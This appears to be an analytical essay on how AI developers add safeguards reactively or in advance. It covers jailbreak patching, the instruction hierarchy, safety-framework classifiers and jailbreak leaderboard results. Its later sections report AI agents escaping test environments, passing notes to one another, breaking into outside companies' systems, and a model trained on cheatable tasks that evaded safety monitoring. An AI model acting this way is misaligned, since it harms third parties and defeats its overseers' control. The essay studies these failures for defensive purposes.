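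Attack-for-hire websites are a better test. For a few dollars a month, these "booters" let customers flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured what followed. (Some of them had helped the police to monitor and rank the sites.)

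More than half of the seized booter sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40%, for about six weeks at most. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. All of those booters returned, typically within two days, and this time the number of attacks barely changed.

The recovery in attacks suggests that many customers found another booter, since half the market was still open. Yet some operators left the business, and customers in online forums became more worried about getting caught. In an earlier campaign aimed at customers, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds from December 2017 to June 2018 on search adverts warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on other countries continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after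 the adverts ended.

Many booter customers are teenagers who want to win a computer game, which is probably why a warning could put them off. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the study, argues that it would be a win if the only people still using booters were more committed criminals. Similarly, a patch that stops people who copy jailbreaks from a website may prevent a lot of misuse, even if experts soon find another jailbreak.

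### Do flaws run out?

Even if attackers keep coming back, patching could still win by using up the flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted in 2004 that this was happening. A friendly researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer, which publishes a fix. Attackers then learn about the flaw too, and they exploit it on machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Call the damage from this C₁. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless a criminal finds the same flaw, which has some probability p. In that case, there is a period of secret attacks, with damage C₂, before the flaw becomes public and causes C₁ as well. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

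p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₁

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, publication is worthwhile only when p, the chance that a criminal will find a particular flaw, is above 80%. That chance is much lower if software contains an almost endless supply of flaws.

Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, which should make the rate at which people find new flaws in one version of a program fall over time. He found no clear decline in four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, and could not rule out a constant rate. The most optimistic curve for all the flaws in his database implied that finding half of them took about two and a half years.

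A year later, Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that the database was too unreliable to settle the question. Its dates could be off by months, it omitted many flaws, and it often didn't show when a flaw had entered the software. He worked out the ages of the flaws in one release of OpenBSD, an operating system. Two statistical models fitted the data acceptably, and both implied that flaws were running out, but he warned that other models might fit without implying this.

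Ozment also found that different people often discovered the same flaw in Microsoft's products within a short time, which raises p and strengthens the case for publishing fixes. In a note added to the paper, he reports that his 2006 study with Stuart Schechter used more data and found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code still declined over time, but that the decline began later and was slower than he had first estimated.

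So patching probably makes old code safer, but it takes years. Both sides were also studying the easiest case, in which the software changes only when it is repaired. New features bring new flaws, and repairs can too, as Schell's team found with Multics. Rescorla assumed that repairs never introduce flaws, which favoured patching.

An AI developer that replaces its model every few months may have to start again with each release, at least on the safeguards trained into the model. The developer also can't work through a complete list of jailbreaks, because anyone can write a new one. The number of kinds of jailbreak could be limited, but that helps the developer only if each fix covers a whole kind.

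### One example of each jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a repair could block a jailbreak and everything similar to it. They suggested that developers might never build a model that resists every jailbreak, but could watch for new ones and quickly make repairs of this kind.

They took six known jailbreak strategies and prepared two sets of test attacks for each. One set used the strategy in a form the defence would have seen, and the other used a variant it would not have seen. The defence worked as follows:

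1. The developer observes one successful jailbreak of each kind.
2. A language model writes many imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers asked for 1,000 per strategy.
3. The developer trains a classifier on the imitations, mixed with harmless requests.
4. The classifier checks new requests before they reach the main model.

Averaged over three models, attacks of the familiar form succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and unseen variants succeeded 93.6% less often. Much of the improvement came from training the classifier on imitations of the original examples. When it was trained only on repeated copies of those examples, 12% of all the test attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of imitations.

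Another defence used the same imitations to write text patterns for a filter to block. After one example, it cut familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but did much worse against the variants. Spam filters that searched for fixed phrases had the same weakness. How narrow a patch is depends partly on how the developer makes it.

The classifier also refused few additional harmless requests. The researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals at about the original level. They concede that the classifier may have benefited from training on the same kind of harmless requests used in the test.

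These results count against one step in the argument by Williams-King and his co-authors, that a patch stops one attack but not its variants. Here the patch stopped most of the variants, but the researchers chose those variants themselves. Real attackers would see which attempts failed and adjust, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it. They also didn't hold back an entire strategy to see whether training on five would protect against a sixth. Every attack was a user's request, so the experiment didn't test how the classifier handles instructions hidden in a file or web page.

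The models are now old, but the approach still looks relevant. Peng and colleagues recommended monitoring use for new jailbreaks and paying outsiders to report them. By 2026 Anthropic was doing both for its strongest models. But its bug bounty results don't show how well rapid response works, because Fable 5's classifiers were already in place at launch.

### When reaction fails

**Fixing what was attacked is not enough when a single loss is intolerable.** In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs the owner 2.5% of the asset, so it makes sense to accept a few attacks to learn where to spend on defense. Barth and colleagues say their method doesn't suit catastrophic attacks, because the defender never gets to use what they learned.

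For AI misuse, Peng and colleagues think much depends on how many exchanges it takes to do harm. The developer has time to notice and repair the fault if someone needs a jailbroken model's help for weeks, but not if they need only one answer. A 93.6% reduction still leaves the variants succeeding at about one-sixteenth of their old rate. That rate would ruin most spammers, who depend on volume, but it might be enough for a person who needs to succeed once. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial first, such as making the model swear, because the developer may then see it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

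**Nobody sees the abuse.** In Barth's model, the defender learns the attacker's whole path after every round, and Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. Real defenders often see less. Rescorla cites an estimate that criminals keep a newly found flaw to themselves for about a month on average, but says there are no good data. He expects large-scale attacks to be discovered quickly, because one will eventually hit a machine whose owner is paying attention. Abuse aimed at a few people can last much longer, as suggested by the years of suspicious activity from the same phone network addresses.

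Open-weight models are the extreme case. When someone runs a downloaded copy on their own computer, the developer has no record of what they ask. Even if the developer hears about a jailbreak and fixes it in the next version, copies already downloaded remain vulnerable to it.

**Entry points multiply faster than repairs.** A simple calculation shows how the pace of launches and the delay in covering them combine. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose new entry points appear at random, at an average of 6 a year, and the defender takes 4 months to cover each one. The average number open at any time is the rate multiplied by the delay:

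6 per year × ⅓ year = 2

If the launches are independent of each other, the number open at any time follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of random events. The chance that none is open is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. Halving the delay to 2 months leaves 1 open on average and raises that chance to about 37%.

| Delay before an entry point is covered | Average number open | Chance that none is open |
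|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 13.5% |
| 2 months | 1 | 37% |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 61% |
| About 6 days | 0.1 | 90% |

The delay includes the time before anyone notices a problem, because a purely reactive defender doesn't start work until abuse appears. Faster repairs can't shorten that time. Launching half of the new entry points with protection already in place would help as much as halving the whole delay.

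This calculation favors the defender because it assumes that work on one entry point never delays work on another. Suppose instead that a single team covers entry points one at a time, and that the time each takes follows an exponential distribution. If the team can cover 8 a year on average while 6 appear, an average of about 3 will be open at any time, including the one it is working on. If it can cover only 7 a year, that average doubles to 6. If it can cover 6 or fewer, the backlog tends to keep growing.

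## How AI safeguards came to be where they are

Defenders can cut the delay sharply by starting work before any abuse appears, and AI developers have sometimes done this. They have tended to act early against the harms they feared most, such as help with biological weapons. They acted on many other harms only after abuse appeared, and in one case they took almost two years to address a trick that anyone could type.

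### Early limits and a mistaken forecast

OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3 in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the safeguards of that period. Staff reviewed what developers planned to build, and the company limited each account's usage and the length of each output. OpenAI was worried about influence operations, in which people had previously written long misleading texts by hand, and it expected that a language model could write them instead.

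The actual misuse was much more varied. OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, some of them to promote dubious medical products or to role-play racist fantasies. A pilot study then found that the length caps had little effect on violations of its policies. The company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they make misleading content look popular. A safeguard added before any abuse can therefore be as narrow as one added in response to it, because its designers base it on a forecast that may be wrong.

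Refusal training grew out of research. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions to make progress on long-term alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend. Customers also preferred these models. Developers now use similar training to teach refusals, typically with thousands of examples, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The refusals apply however users reach the model, but only when the model recognises a request as forbidden.

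Filters came at about the same time. In August 2022 OpenAI released an improved version of its moderation tool, which flags text that is sexual, hateful or violent, or that promotes self-harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, presented it as protection against "possible misuse". OpenAI had two years of misuse to learn from by then. The tool was free for checking the output of OpenAI's own models, but it protected an app only if the developer sent it the text and acted on the result. OpenAI later extended the tool to images and made it more accurate in languages other than English. According to OpenAI's current guide, it still doesn't classify audio.

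### Fixes that followed attacks

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users swapped jailbreaks in online communities. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that OpenAI eventually patched many of them, but new variants kept appearing. These patches are the clearest example of AI safeguards added in response to abuse. The article gives no dates or counts, so it doesn't show how quickly new variants appeared or whether fewer people ended up using jailbreaks.

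The slowest fix was for a stock phrase that made a model ignore its developer's instructions. People on X used it to take control of automated accounts. Williams-King and colleagues calculate that the phrase worked for 22 months, until July 2024. That month OpenAI released a small model with a new defence. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), the version of this model offered to developers was the first to have the defence, so OpenAI's other models still lacked it when the 22 months ended.

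Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, had described the defence three months earlier. They trained a model to rank instructions by where they came from. The app developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, and text from web pages and other tools ranks lowest. The training used two kinds of example:

- For instructions that agree, the researchers took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the request whole.
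- For instructions that conflict, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the instruction hierarchy the first training-based response to prompt injection, a problem it dates to 2022. The response came late, but it helped with more than prompt injection. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, even though Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left them out of the training. However, someone who asks for help with a crime may not be contradicting any earlier instruction, in which case the hierarchy alone gives the model no reason to refuse.

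Other additions followed reports of harm to people. In 2025 OpenAI published an account of how ChatGPT deals with users who may hurt themselves or others. Gizmodo notes that it came amid coverage of violent incidents reportedly linked to the chatbot, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Human reviewers look at conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and can contact the police. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that in October OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to a model it had updated to recognise distress. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI was reacting to the reports of harm. Its moderation tool had included a self-harm category since 2022, but labelling text is much simpler than handling a long conversation with someone in distress.

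Account bans almost always follow abuse. OpenAI (2025) reported that in three months it had disrupted scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. A ban blocks every request from an account, but it doesn't stop the same people from using a new account unless the company recognises them.

It is harder to tell when or why OpenAI began screening fine-tuning data. Threads on its developer forum suggest that it was doing so by mid-2025, but they don't show what prompted it. One customer asked why OpenAI had rejected a training file that its public moderation tool had passed, and another complained that it blocked jobs inconsistently. OpenAI apparently checked fine-tuning data more strictly than the tool it gave app developers would have. Checking a training file can't establish how the model will behave after training.

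### Safeguards triggered by tests

The clearest exceptions to the reactive pattern come from safety frameworks. These are documents in which a company names dangerous abilities in advance and commits itself to protections for any model that has them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, count at least 12 companies with such a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025. Anthropic's works roughly like this:

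1. The company sets a threshold. One is the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It tests new models on tasks related to that ability.
3. If the tests can't show that a model is safely below the threshold, the company applies stronger protections.

Under the third step, doubt about a model is enough to trigger a safeguard, even without an incident. This happened with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model had been well below the threshold but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic decided to protect the next model whether or not the protections proved necessary, partly to practise before they were needed.

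The main protection was a set of classifiers that check both requests and answers. Anthropic wrote down which uses it would prohibit, which were acceptable but close to dangerous, and which were plainly harmless. It then generated examples of all three and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers ran the same way wherever customers used the model, including on other companies' platforms, and vetted organisations could get exemptions.

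At first, Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few requests, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Experts had advised it that making such weapons takes a long time and many steps, so an attacker would need help repeatedly.

A month later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) took a similar position, rejecting the idea that a developer should "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". The company had already put monitors for biological misuse on every product that offered its most advanced models, including models still below its own threshold. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and other tools, and treated it as above the threshold, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe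 biological harm. Google DeepMind also strengthened its protections in 2025 because its tests could not rule out such help.

*Risky Business*, an assessment by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, also treats OpenAI's decision as proactive, and no known attack had forced it. The outside assessment is useful because companies have an interest in describing their own decisions as cautious.

Although there was no known attack, The Decoder reported in 2026 that hundreds of people had tried to misuse ChatGPT by asking it for poison and bioweapon recipes. Some received step-by-step guides that, according to employees, a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals also hinder health researchers.

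### Cybersecurity in 2026

OpenAI applied the same approach to hacking in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing passwords. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors also send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

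Many security requests are ambiguous. A program's owner and a thief might use the same words to ask a model to find the program's weaknesses. No filter can tell them apart from the request alone, so OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a check on the person instead. Users who pass it can do security work that the monitors might otherwise interrupt, but they must still follow the company's rules.

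By 2026, developers were vetting who could use their strongest systems, which was partly a return to old practice. OpenAI had started in 2020 with a waiting list and reviews of planned uses, and dropped the waiting list once it felt more confident about detecting misuse.

Anthropic went furthest, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners, who could look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI later limited access to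 its own similar technology.

Anthropic had said that a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. It made that release in June with Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers send flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic built the cybersecurity classifier in anticipation of attacks that the new abilities would make easier. It broadened the biology and chemistry classifier from a narrow filter to one that caught most requests on those subjects, because the models had improved and it was worried about well-resourced groups. It added a third classifier to detect distillation, the training of a competing model on Claude's answers, after finding large-scale attempts.

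Three days after the launch, the safeguards built in advance needed a patch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. By the end of the month it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls.

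Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the patch prevented little harm. It also made the classifiers flag more harmless coding requests. The patch was reactive, since Anthropic fitted it to one reported method.

### Sorting the safeguards

| Safeguard | Date | Before or after abuse | What it covers | What it leaves out |
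|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use and length | From 2020 | Before | The account and the amount of text | Harmful short texts |
| Refusal training | By early 2022 | Before, then patched after jailbreaks | The model's answers on every route | Requests it fails to recognise |
| Moderation tool | August 2022 | Both | Text, and later images, that an app submits | Audio, and apps that don't use it |
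| Ranking of instructions | July 2024 | After | Conflicts between instructions | Harmful requests that contradict nothing |
| Weapons classifiers | May 2025 | Before any known attack | Requests and answers on hosted models | Other harms and single facts |
| Screening of fine-tuning files | By mid-2025 | Unclear | Customers' training examples | The altered model's behavior |
| Rerouting of sensitive conversations | October 2025 | Probably after | Conversations in ChatGPT | Distress that it fails to detect |
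| Cyber monitors and rerouting | February 2026 | Both | Security requests on hosted models | Whatever the weaker model can do |
| Vetted access for cyber work | February 2026 | Both | Who can use the strongest abilities | Misuse by approved users |

The cyber safeguards count as "both" because developers added them after smaller attacks but before the large-scale ones they feared. By then, Anthropic had discovered Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

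Williams-King and his co-authors wrote in January 2025 that defenders were mainly reactive. That describes the period before their paper much better than the period since. The weapons classifiers came four months later, and the cyber safeguards came the following year. But companies have become less reactive mostly about a few severe harms that they had written into their frameworks. An unlisted harm has no threshold to trigger a safeguard, so it probably still has to show up as abuse before companies add one.

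### Why additions cluster

Incidents attract attention and staff. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy, and it shifted its detection work towards the cases it was seeing. A company can also patch only what it hears about. According to The Star, some people keep new jailbreaks private so that developers won't patch them. Companies therefore tend to patch the methods that people publish or report, which may not be the most harmful. The Fable 5 patch came 18 days after the government's order, and the method it addressed gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

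Developers don't fix every weakness reported to them. In April 2026 a security company, LayerX, found an easy way to get Claude to attack a computer network and told Anthropic, but the method still worked weeks later. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. A developer can lose customers by patching a gap, so it has a reason to leave some open.

Different teams and companies also control different entry points. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that one AI product can involve a model provider, a customer who builds on the model, and outside data and systems that neither of them runs. The customer can add a new tool by giving the model a description of it. This takes no retraining, and the model provider may have no part in the decision. A new entry point can therefore appear quickly, and a different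 team or company may be responsible for safeguarding it.

The evidence that each product team within a company protects its own entry points is indirect. OpenAI first put its ranking of instructions into one small model on its developer service. It added product-specific safeguards to ChatGPT agent because the agent could type commands into a terminal and would reach more people than an earlier agent had. Both steps are what one would expect if teams worked separately. The weapons safeguards covered many products at once, probably because they came from company-wide frameworks.

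Cost matters too. Rescorla puts the initial training of a leading model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is much cheaper but can have side effects. The models Wallace and colleagues trained sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. A separate classifier lets the developer leave the main model unchanged. AI Frontiers explains that Anthropic can update its classifiers by changing the written list of harms behind them. Anthropic aims to strengthen them against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. But a classifier adds to the cost of every request. An early version needed about 20% more computing, though Anthropic later reduced this.

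The choice of training data is the hardest stage to revisit. OpenAI had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have, because it thought of the model as an internal research project. It later cleaned the data for newer models using classifiers it had built to detect policy violations, but cleaning data doesn't change a model already trained on it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing dangerous material before training protects open-weight models more robustly than most later measures. A developer that sees the need only after release has to train a new model, so it usually adds a filter to the hosted service instead, which doesn't protect downloaded copies.

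## What happens when AI systems gain new entry points

By July 2026, the best filters on hosted models had become hard to bypass through the chat box. That month, testers at the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest public model, and found no universal jailbreak. In the same month, OpenAI was running copies of the model in its own test system with the filters switched off to measure what the model could do, and some of those copies took part in a break-in at another company.

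Evidence about the other entry points is less clear, and some of it is indirect. It mostly suggests that a safeguard works where a developer has installed it and does little elsewhere.

### The chat box

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the FAR.AI tests. They started from 67 known ingredients of jailbreaks, most of them public, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The tests covered chemical, biological, and radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each combination went through up to three rounds:

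1. The testers tried it on 8 harmful requests in each area. It went forward in an area only if it worked on at least 4 of them.
2. They tried it on 24 new requests in that area, and again it had to work on half.
3. They tried it on the area's full set of 72 requests. If it worked on at least 54 of them (75%), they counted it as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
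|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than as absolute prices. The counts are probably too low. The team tested the automated graders, which decided whether each answer was usable, on 600 answers that people had labelled. The graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were technically correct.

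The Grok and Gemini results support the pessimistic thesis. All the models refused almost every plainly worded request, at least in chemistry and explosives, so Grok had safeguards. But more than three-quarters of the expert's combinations got past them in at least one area. The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 also supports the thesis. The number of expert combinations that were universal for biology fell from 10 to 0, while in the other four areas it stayed about level or rose. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer model. A repair confined to one kind of harm would produce this pattern. But the testers measured only the outcome, and a general change could also have helped only in biology.

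The Claude and GPT results count against the thesis, or at least against the claim that patches stop one attack but miss similar ones. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they mostly rewrote the prompts, keeping only the underlying idea. A filter that only blocked known wording should have let some of these through. The previous models from the same two companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of these defences to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards.

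Zero successes in 1,000 random draws still leaves some room for undiscovered jailbreaks. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of missing every time would be

(1 − p)^1000

which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. So the result is compatible with a working share of up to roughly 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The expert's 500 failures suggest that the true number is much lower, since the expert did far better than chance against the weaker models.

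A bigger limitation is that the team excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and adjusts. These take more resources, but Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros therefore show that two companies' safeguards hold against a wide range of fixed attacks. They are much weaker evidence of how those safeguards would fare against a determined person who keeps trying, and the argument about displacement is mostly about such people.

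Such a person could also switch providers. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model could "shop around" for another. Their tests don't show anyone doing this, but it would take much less effort than inventing a new attack. Booter customers apparently did something similar after the FBI's seizures.

### Other languages and media

Some of FAR.AI's combinations also translated the request or put it into an image. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so those models' safeguards seem to have carried over reasonably well to translated and image-based requests. The team withheld which techniques worked best to avoid helping attackers, so the published results don't show whether Grok and Gemini were weaker in other languages or with images than in plain English text.

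The test did not cover spoken conversation. Protection there may depend on the app, because an app that relies on OpenAI's moderation tool has to turn speech into text first.

### Further training

OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning files works best if dangerous training data looks dangerous, and an experiment at Anthropic suggests that it may not.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained one of its larger models on 80 real training exercises in which a model could get a good score by cheating. Anthropic doesn't describe the exercises' subject matter as harmful. In simulations after this training, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy an automated grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety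 monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

The experiment shows that a model can lose safe behaviour in one area through training on something else. A file-by-file check for forbidden content would be unlikely to predict this. A filter on the altered model's answers could still catch the weapons advice, provided the developer keeps it running. The experiment did not test a fine-tuning service, because Anthropic controlled the whole process and chose the exercises for their faults, which an ordinary customer would have no reason to do.

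### Downloaded weights

FAR.AI's own methods show, on a small scale, how little protection comes with downloaded weights. To build the tests, the team needed a model to write hundreds of harmful requests and then answer them, so that graders would know what a harmful answer looked like. It used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. It then needed other models to rate the requests, and chose open-weight ones because hosted models often refused. The researchers had good reasons to use the models with the weakest safeguards, but an attacker would choose them too.

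Refusals that come with a download may still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this into a mathematical model of whether to release a system's weights. Skilled attackers strip the safeguards out and get the full benefit. Casual misuse falls from m to

(1 − δ) × m

where δ is the share that the built-in refusals deter. Commey assumes that both effects exist and leaves their size for others to measure.

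The same model also describes what happens if the developer keeps the weights private. Attackers and defenders then look for a substitute, such as a foreign model or stolen weights, and each group finds one after a random delay. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, then releasing the weights today raises its expected capability t years from now by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is the value of the model to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, who have fewer contacts and less money. After one year, release would have added 39% of q for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. An amateur with no other source would gain nearly all of it.

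On these assumptions, keeping a model behind hosted safeguards mainly holds back amateurs, and it hinders ordinary defenders more than professional attackers. Commey doesn't conclude that release is better, because amateurs can do a lot of damage and nobody can recall a copied file. The rate at which attackers find substitutes is also a guess, and the comparison reverses if they find them more slowly than defenders do.

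### Test systems without the public safeguards

Before deciding what protection a model needs, developers test how well it can hack, with its filters switched off so that the score reflects its real ability. A test system is therefore an entry point to a dangerous model with few of the usual checks. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in tests. They were concerned that developers would fail to notice dangerous abilities, but that summer the testing itself caused damage.

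After OpenAI disclosed its July break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

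All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company. Each exercise gave the model a fictional story, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from that machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because someone had misconfigured the system.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database |
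| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic then checked its public safeguards and found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents, the ones it studied closely. A separate safeguard that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two of them. The company made these findings in hindsight, but they are plausible because the classifiers are meant to detect open attacks on companies.

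This contrasts with the FAR.AI results, even though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. With classifiers running at the chat box, 1,500 attempts produced no universal jailbreak. Without them, the model attacked strangers during an exercise. The two situations differ in other ways, most obviously because the model had been told to hack something in the exercise. Still, much of the safety that outsiders measure at the chat box comes from safeguards around the model, which don't go with it when it is used elsewhere. That was true of these classifiers even though Anthropic built them in anticipation of large attacks.

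From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and paused most new features. It admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which someone outside the company had got wrong.

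In principle, the model's own training should have been a second layer of protection. When Anthropic later simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their real rate could be lower. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

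One of the omissions therefore looks especially easy to fix. None of the four sets of instructions said which systems the model could attack. Anthropic now asks every outside tester to specify this, and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the system, which may turn out to be false. It also asks them to check before each test that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the test as it runs. When Anthropic announced these practices in August, it was still working on similar ones for partners who use Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards in their ordinary work.

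### A patch that lasted two days

OpenAI's test system did have a barrier between its models and the internet. The models got through it twice, and the second time was after a repair. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave notes for each other in an internal software store, then use it to reach the internet |
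| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of the store. An alert goes off, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | The store crashes. OpenAI rebuilds it, blocks the paths the agents had used and removes a shared password |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
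| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and discloses it |

The repair blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store. But less than 47 hours after the store came back online, agents were on the internet again, and they went on to exploit a previously unknown flaw. Over the following days they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

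This is the closest case in the AI record to the hustlers at the bus terminal, who returned to the same phones with a different dialling code. The hustlers wanted money, whereas training partly explains the model's behaviour. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the notes and the internet access were available, and OpenAI found that it had been rewarding similar behaviour. The model therefore still tended to look for a way out after the engineers repaired the store.

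The tests also gave it a reason to look, because their 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI says the filters on its public products would have flagged this activity, and that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. In preliminary experiments, just running the model with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but Anthropic's very similar findings make its claims easier to believe.

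It can also be argued that staff decisions contributed more to the failure than the patch did. In May, staff had seen agents using the store to communicate and reach the internet, and in June an alert led them to the test responsible. OpenAI acknowledges that early signals could have triggered a faster response. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, one day after the repair, when the people in charge of incidents had not understood that the agents were cooperating. After the break-in, it removed the store from the research environment.

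### What agents read

The message board was also a new entry point into the agents. An agent that opened it found messages from strangers, some of whom asked for help with an attack.

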